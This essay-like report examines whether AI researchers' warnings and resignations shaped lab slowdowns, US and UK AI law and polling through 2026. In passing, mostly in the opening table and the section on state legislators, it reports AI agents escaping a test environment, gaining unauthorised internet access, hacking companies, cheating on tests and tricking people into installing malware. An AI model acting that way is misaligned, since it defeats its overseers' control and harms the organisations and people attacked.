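| **OpenAI's pause in August** | security and alignment, after a model escaped its test environment | almost certainly |
| **OpenAI's pause in September** | a model gained unauthorised internet access | almost certainly |
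| **Anthropic's embedded evaluators** | faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face | probably, perhaps later |
| **Anthropic's delay until January** | better security and alignment, with no incident | unclear |

OpenAI could hardly have continued as before after July and September, with or without the employee statement, because training agents after they had broken into another firm would have invited lawsuits and government investigations. The employees may have affected the length and scope of the pauses, but nobody outside OpenAI has published evidence of this.

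The resignations came too late to have caused the August pause, but their timing fits the events of September better. Jacob Coxon's warnings reached a huge audience on 8 September, Bloomberg reported Altman's remarks about a joint pause on 11 September, and Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. Infobae observed that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him. Siddiqui also lists resignations, viral warnings and the security incidents as the background to OpenAI's more cautious mood. However, a company is unlikely to decide within four days to open its offices and internal systems to outsiders, so Coxon more likely affected the timing of Amodei's essay than its proposals.

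At the end of September more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on how quickly AI might automate AI research. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that they found some tentative extrapolations that point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The paper came too late to influence the September pause. It supports Anthropic's waiting period, although Amodei had already given the same worry on 12 September as a reason for pacing.

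Anthropic's delay is the hardest step to explain because it had no obvious trigger. The prospect of regulation may have influenced its timing. The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Lotz notes that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that already follows the rules it proposes is in a better position to shape the law. But this explains Amodei's late-November essay about legislation better than it explains the six-week delay, since he could have proposed the same law without delaying.

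The stock market could have encouraged or discouraged a slowdown at Anthropic. The company had confidentially filed for a public offering when Amodei published his first essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Talk of slowing down might have worried investors who wanted growth or reassured those who feared a disaster. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. It announced the delay 11 days later, when the news could no longer lower the sale price. The delay is therefore a weaker signal than it would have been before the sale, though Anthropic's founders and staff still owned shares that could lose value.

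The statement is also hard to separate from the decisions because some of the same people were behind both. Amodei and Pachocki probably signed because they had already changed their minds. The ordinary employees who signed may have had more influence, since they showed managers that a slowdown would be popular with staff whom rivals were trying to hire.

Amodei gives some evidence that companies respond to this kind of pressure. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers influence labs through where they choose to work as well as through what they sign. However, the story flatters his company, so he is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second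 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but adds that candidates may name a safety practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of the practice's importance.

### What continued in the meantime

Both companies released new models despite the slowdowns. OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra later that month, but the perplexity figures it published in November included GPT-6.2, which scored far better than GPT-5.2, and an internal model that scored better still. The figures do not include training dates, so they are consistent with a complete halt in late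 September, but not with a lasting one.

Anthropic's research continued too. On the day it announced the delay of one model, it also disclosed that other unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major encryption standards, according to Business Standard.

This is consistent with Amodei's proposal, since he had promised that progress would still seem fast, but it makes the slowdowns look modest. A model due in the summer of 2027 may come out in the autumn instead. Anthropic's delay is about a quarter as long as the pause that the 2023 letter requested, and it binds one company instead of all of them.

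Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he doubts that spreading them makes up for a faster race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Other critics suspect that the leading labs want a slower race because they are ahead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and he promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Two companies that agree to slow down together can save money and keep their places, much like a cartel that limits production, so the labs need the government's permission to coordinate.

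Whether pacing favours the leaders depends on which labs the limit covers. Suppose one lab is a year ahead of a rival and both would normally progress at the same speed. If a rule halves the speed of only the leading lab, the rival catches up after two years. If it halves the speed of both, the rival needs two years to reach the point where the leader is today. A limit that applies only at the frontier should therefore help smaller companies, while a general one would protect the largest.

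The other rules Amodei wants are more likely to favour incumbents. He would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and to submit to tests by government agencies or licensed auditors, whose findings could lead a regulator to block a release. A company worth a trillion dollars can afford this more easily than a start-up, unless the law exempts models below a certain level of capability.

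He also wants stricter controls on advanced chips for China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Distillation is one of the main ways for trailing developers to catch up. One reason for the crackdown is safety, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it would also protect Anthropic's income. Willison pointed out that Anthropic was conspicuously absent from a July letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban on them. But pacing is hard to reconcile with publishing the most capable models, because nobody can slow down the people who have already downloaded one.

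The suspicion that Anthropic wanted only to preserve its lead fits the proposed rules better than the delay, because Anthropic postponed its own training while OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs remained free to catch up. A company with only that motive would have waited for a rule that bound its rivals too.

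## Effects on law and public opinion

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment at any time, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Researchers have therefore also tried to get laws passed and to persuade the voters who might demand them. Governments have often acted on AI soon after a prominent warning, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warning caused the action. They were also reacting to ChatGPT, to company lobbyists and, in 2026, to AI agents that broke into real organisations.

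### Three tests of influence

Three questions help to tell whether researchers influenced a decision or their actions only coincided with it: did they act before it, did the people who made it cite them, and would it probably have happened without them?

The order of events can rule out influence but cannot prove it. A citation is better evidence, although politicians also cite experts to justify decisions they have already made. What would have happened without the letter matters most and is hardest to know. Suppose a governor would sign 70 of 100 AI bills without letters from scientists, and 80 if scientists wrote in support of each one. If they wrote, all 80 laws would follow a letter, and he might quote the scientists each time he signed, but he would have signed only ten of the bills because of the letters.

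### Britain's taskforce and summit, 2023

The British government announced a taskforce on large AI models on 13 March 2023, in a review of its foreign and defence policy. The pause letter is dated nine days later, so it cannot have prompted the announcement. When ministers gave the taskforce £100 million in April, they talked about both safety and building British capability. That spring's warnings more likely influenced the taskforce's work than its creation. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had just published an essay urging labs to slow the race to "God-like AI". He had the taskforce test frontier models for dangerous abilities, and it became the institute that Geoffrey Irving later joined.

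There is better evidence that the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was a result of the warnings. Rishi Sunak announced it on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the statement in full and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. The speech links the researchers' statement to his reasoning.

Sunak had other reasons too. On 24 May he had met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, and the communiqué already mentioned existential threats. He also wanted Britain to lead in AI regulation after leaving the European Union. His officials had probably thought of an international summit before the statement came out, since eight days is very little time to conceive one. He might well have held an AI summit anyway, but he would have been much less likely to devote it to catastrophic risk if the field's best-known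 scientists had not spent the spring warning about it.

In July 2023, more than 1,300 experts sought to calm fears about AI by signing a letter from BCS, the British professional body for computing, that described AI as a force for good and not a threat to humanity. At the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they accepted no binding duties.

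### California's SB 1047, 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose negligence led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

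The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, which in California means it helped develop the proposal and campaigned for it. People who worry about extreme risks thus influenced the text before scientists wrote letters endorsing it. In August, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

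Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped launch deep learning, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt open-source developers and university research. Nancy Pelosi cited Li when announcing her own opposition to the bill. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun also campaigned against it. Legislators could therefore find eminent scientists on either side, and each side accused the other of having a financial interest. Li had just founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was fighting the bill. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had co-founded a company that might have gained business from safety rules, and gave up his shares in it.

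Both chambers passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that regulating only the largest models gave the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same day he asked Li and two other academics to help him design better rules.

Li easily meets the first two tests, because she spoke out weeks before the veto and Newsom chose her as an adviser, but she probably did not change the outcome. Most of the large AI companies, many investors and several Democratic members of Congress wanted a veto, and Newsom had publicly worried about harming an industry California depends on. The letters supporting the bill also came in time, but they could not outweigh this opposition and Newsom's own concerns. They may have made a veto politically harder, which would help explain why he immediately promised a replacement.

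### SB 53, 2025

Newsom's other two advisers were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined the board of Bengio's LawZero. Their group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended that California collect reports of incidents, protect whistleblowers and make AI developers disclose more about their safety practices.

Wiener had introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January. In July he added duties to publish safety information and report incidents, and said that he was following the report. Newsom also credited the report when he signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The researchers' report therefore came before the expanded bill, and both Wiener and Newsom cited it. The third test also favours the researchers, at least for the parts Wiener added. Newsom had already vetoed one of his bills, so Wiener had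 good reason to follow advice that Newsom had requested.

Under SB 53 the largest developers have to publish a safety framework and tell the state about serious incidents, and California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects whistleblowers, which might help some lab employees who report a danger. But it does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it creates no new liability for catastrophes. The scientists with the clearest influence on Californian law were thus the ones the governor had picked, and they got a weaker law than the one Hinton and Bengio had called the minimum. The campaigners for SB 1047 still deserve some of the credit, because Newsom is unlikely to have appointed the group without their bill to veto.

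### New York and Illinois

Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which Hinton and Bengio supported. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. California's example probably affected the final text more than the two scientists' endorsement did, because they endorsed a bill that its sponsors had already written, while Hochul could copy a law that the industry had largely accepted. Illinois later passed its own law, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech and Senator Mary Edly-Allen.

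On 3 September 2026 these four legislators and Wiener published *A JOINT STATEMENT OF STATE LEGISLATIVE SPONSORS OF FRONTIER AI SAFETY LAWS* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), in which they called on every frontier lab to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate the framework together, and third parties could verify that each lab was complying. The legislators thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

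The legislators gave as their reason recent incidents in which AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They did not mention the lab employees who had signed Pacing the Frontier five weeks earlier, but they borrowed the employees' unusual phrase in writing of initiatives "to pace the frontier". This suggests that they had read the July statement, though it is weaker evidence than a citation. Neither Coxon's resignation nor the slowdowns that companies announced that autumn led to the three state laws, since the legislators described the laws as already enacted.

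In July the employees asked the US government to build the means for a slowdown, but in September the state legislators who wrote the country's strongest AI laws asked the companies to arrange one. Bores and colleagues stressed that they still wanted state, federal and international action. But an agreement among the labs might need a federal antitrust exemption, which state legislators cannot grant.

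### Washington after the resignations

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September immediately affected what national politicians said about AI. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders promised to introduce a bill to halt AI development and outlaw superintelligence. He wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it might endanger humanity's future (AP, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development*, 2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", and that a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

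Sanders's announcement has a documented link to the insiders' warnings, which he cited as a reason within a day. However, he had called for AI safeguards before Coxon resigned, so he might have introduced a similar bill anyway. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* pointed out that the House of Representatives was starting a seven-week recess, which made any AI law before the new year unlikely. Cruz's remark is more surprising given his record, but it did not commit him to any action.

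President Trump rejected the warnings, calling the alarm about AI a "hoax" and arguing that a slowdown would only help China, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to The New Indian Express. His administration had already resisted regulation by the states. Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, says the White House pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies more transparent. Fiefia publicly defied the White House for months and still won his race for the state Senate.

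On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments cannot be enforced in court. The companies promised to keep internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety, the Associated Press reported.

The accord followed three weeks of public alarm, but there is little evidence beyond the timing that researchers brought it about. Trump had just dismissed their central claim. If they influenced the accord, they probably did so through their employers. Amodei and Altman, two of the main signers, had promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators into their companies, so they gave up little by promising to hire auditors. The president also had his own reasons to be seen to act, with an election five weeks away and more break-ins by AI agents becoming public.

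The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation now looked much more likely, because the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so on those figures the Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

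### Attention after Coxon's resignation

Coxon reached far more people than earlier insiders who had made much the same argument. In Lichtenberg's comparison of figures from X, Jan Leike's post about OpenAI's neglect of safety drew 6.1 million views in 2024, Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter drew about a million in two days in February 2026, and Coxon's posts passed 100 million within days. About a week later, Understanding AI put the total for Coxon's posts at more than 170 million. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), described a surge in public attention that grew further when the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown.

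In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll is a better measure of attention than views on X. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share would be a lot for a dispute that had mostly interested specialists.

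Coxon had about 28 times Leike's audience for a similar message, so circumstances must explain most of the difference. Two of his former colleagues had quickly confirmed what he said, and AI agents had broken into companies throughout the summer. Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Many Americans blame them for higher electricity bills, a grievance the public did not have when Leike resigned. Several pollsters saw opinion turn against data centres in February and March 2026.

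Another possible explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein. A claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A cascade can start by chance, such as when a popular account shares a post at the right moment. It can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he is right.

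### Polls around the spring of 2023

The Pew Research Center asked more than 11,000 Americans the same question before and after the warnings of 2023: whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023, and was still about half two years later.

A rise of 14 points in eight months is very large for a poll of this size, and its timing means that Hinton's resignation, the pause letter and the extinction statement could have contributed. But during the same months, millions of people first used ChatGPT or read about its mistakes and its effects on jobs. The timing alone does not show what caused the rise, and no poll can determine how much of it was due to the scientists and how much to ChatGPT.

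The pause was popular from the start. In April 2023 YouGov told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported it. Wording can make a large difference, though. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked a more balanced question that month, it found only about half in favour and a quarter against.

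### Polls around September 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans in 2026 about the speed of AI development, but none seems to have asked the same people twice. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) report results from before Coxon's resignation. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a result from after it.

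| | Pew Research Center | Economist/YouGov, in Tech Newsday | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | 17–23 February | May | 24–28 September |
| **Too fast** | 63% | 71% | 64% |
| **About right** | 19% | – | 27% |
| **Too slow** | 2% | – | 8% |
| **Not sure** | 16% | – | – |

These figures show no sign of a jump in September. Of the people Pew surveyed in February, excluding those who said they were not sure, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly, more than AP-NORC found seven months later. The comparison is rough, because people who cannot answer "not sure" may choose "about right" instead. Even so, a large majority already agreed with Coxon about the pace of AI before they had heard of him.

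According to The Straits Times, the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollster began asking in March. If both samples had about 1,300 people, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference. Opinion was also worsening before the resignation. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of warming to it.

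Support for slowing AI development depends on the question asked, as it did in 2023. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that when the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 people on 13–15 September about pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. A pause was no more popular in these polls than in April 2023, despite three and a half years of further warnings and hacking by AI agents over the summer.

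People seem to have started to care more about AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that in late May and early June, 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, reported that in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The two questions are very different. Voters could name only two top issues but any number of major factors, and the second question also covered electricity bills. Corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran all ranked above AI. Some of the increase is probably real, but these polls cannot show how much.

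Public concern about AI extends beyond the extinction risk that some researchers fear. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But they worried much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans considered protecting workers about as important as keeping AI under human control.

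### Whether experts change minds

An experiment could test expert influence directly by giving one group a proposal to pause AI and telling a second group that Hinton and Bengio supported it. A third group might learn that LeCun and Ng opposed it, which is closer to what voters hear in practice. Any difference between the groups would measure the effect of the names. The two polls on a pause from April 2023 hint at such an effect, since support was higher when the question mentioned only prominent supporters, but the questions also differed in other ways.

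The *PNAS* study of headlines about AI risk found that people worried more about catastrophe after reading about it, so warnings can change opinions at least briefly. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested the effect of telling people how campaigns use AI to deceive voters. Participants who received this information were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development and use, and to put safety before innovation in regulation. The information persuaded them without requiring trust in a famous scientist's forecast, which suggests that the attack on Hugging Face may have done more for the researchers' cause than their letters did.

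Trust probably also matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023 to examine who supports slowing AI or banning some forms of it. People who saw greater risks or trusted the government more were more likely to support such measures, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Because the survey measured everything at once, it cannot show that changing people's trust would change their views on regulation. But it suggests a difficulty for researchers at frontier labs, since people who are inclined to believe them as company employees may be less inclined to want new laws.

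### Money against regulation, and for it

Laws that researchers had supported also provoked opponents to organise. In August 2025, a year after the fight over SB 1047, technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by more than $100 million, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported. It favours light national regulation instead of differing state laws. Public First, a group funded by Amodei and other advocates of AI safety, campaigned for stricter rules. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections and Public First more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

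Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. One early advertisement claimed that laws like his RAISE Act would "crush innovation", as quoted by WYSU (2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, after Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to help him. The race showed other legislators that writing an AI law could lead to millions of dollars in campaign spending against them.

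The result was less useful to the industry than it looked. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI as saying that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin supports the law Bores wrote, so he has an interest in reading the result this way, and Public First's $15 million must also have helped Bores. But Bores's rival Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on data centres, so Manhattan's voters were not really choosing between a supporter and an opponent of regulation.

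In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, as did ten of the 17 backed by Public First. These rates are weak evidence of either group's influence because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. The winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote an AI law in Colorado. Both know the subject well and could do more to advance a federal law than open letters or pledges could.

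Some Democrats treated the election as a verdict on the AI industry. Bores, quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), called an alliance with the industry's worst parts "kryptonite for a campaign". Hashim, however, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, but *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most regulation, notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only added a zoning rule or an approval step. Voters who object to a noisy data centre nearby may have no opinion on superintelligence. Researchers who want limits on frontier AI have gained allies whose main demand would do little for alignment, except by making computing power scarcer.

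### Alarmism and party politics

Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, writes that people had often dismissed earlier predictions of doom as marketing or as a bid for favourable rules. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, reply that they had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly worried. Private conversations are good evidence that the fear is sincere, though not that it is justified. The marketing explanation also fits poorly with public opinion. By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the exit poll that NDTV Profit cites.

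The charge of alarmism could become more damaging with time. Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. News reports shortened this, and The New Indian Express wrote that he had warned AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. If that year passes without a disaster, many people will remember the warning as a failed prophecy, even if the risk was real and the world was lucky. Bengio wants scientists to state their claims as carefully as Fermi did, which could help prevent this.

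A more immediate danger is that opinion on AI could split along party lines. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in the United States were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. There is a similar reversal between the experiments on election campaigns and the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, although they asked different questions. In the experiments, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats who had read nothing about deception supported a ban on AI. In the poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

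It is unclear how much the researchers contributed to this divide. The YouGov figures cover three years in which Trump returned to office and embraced the AI industry, and many voters take cues from their party's leader. Sanders's enthusiasm for Coxon may also have made the cause look left-wing to some conservatives. But the divide is still small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted how little the parties' supporters differed on AI compared with almost every other issue, and even among Republicans a majority thinks development is too fast. A law that needs Republican votes to survive a veto depends on the divide staying small.
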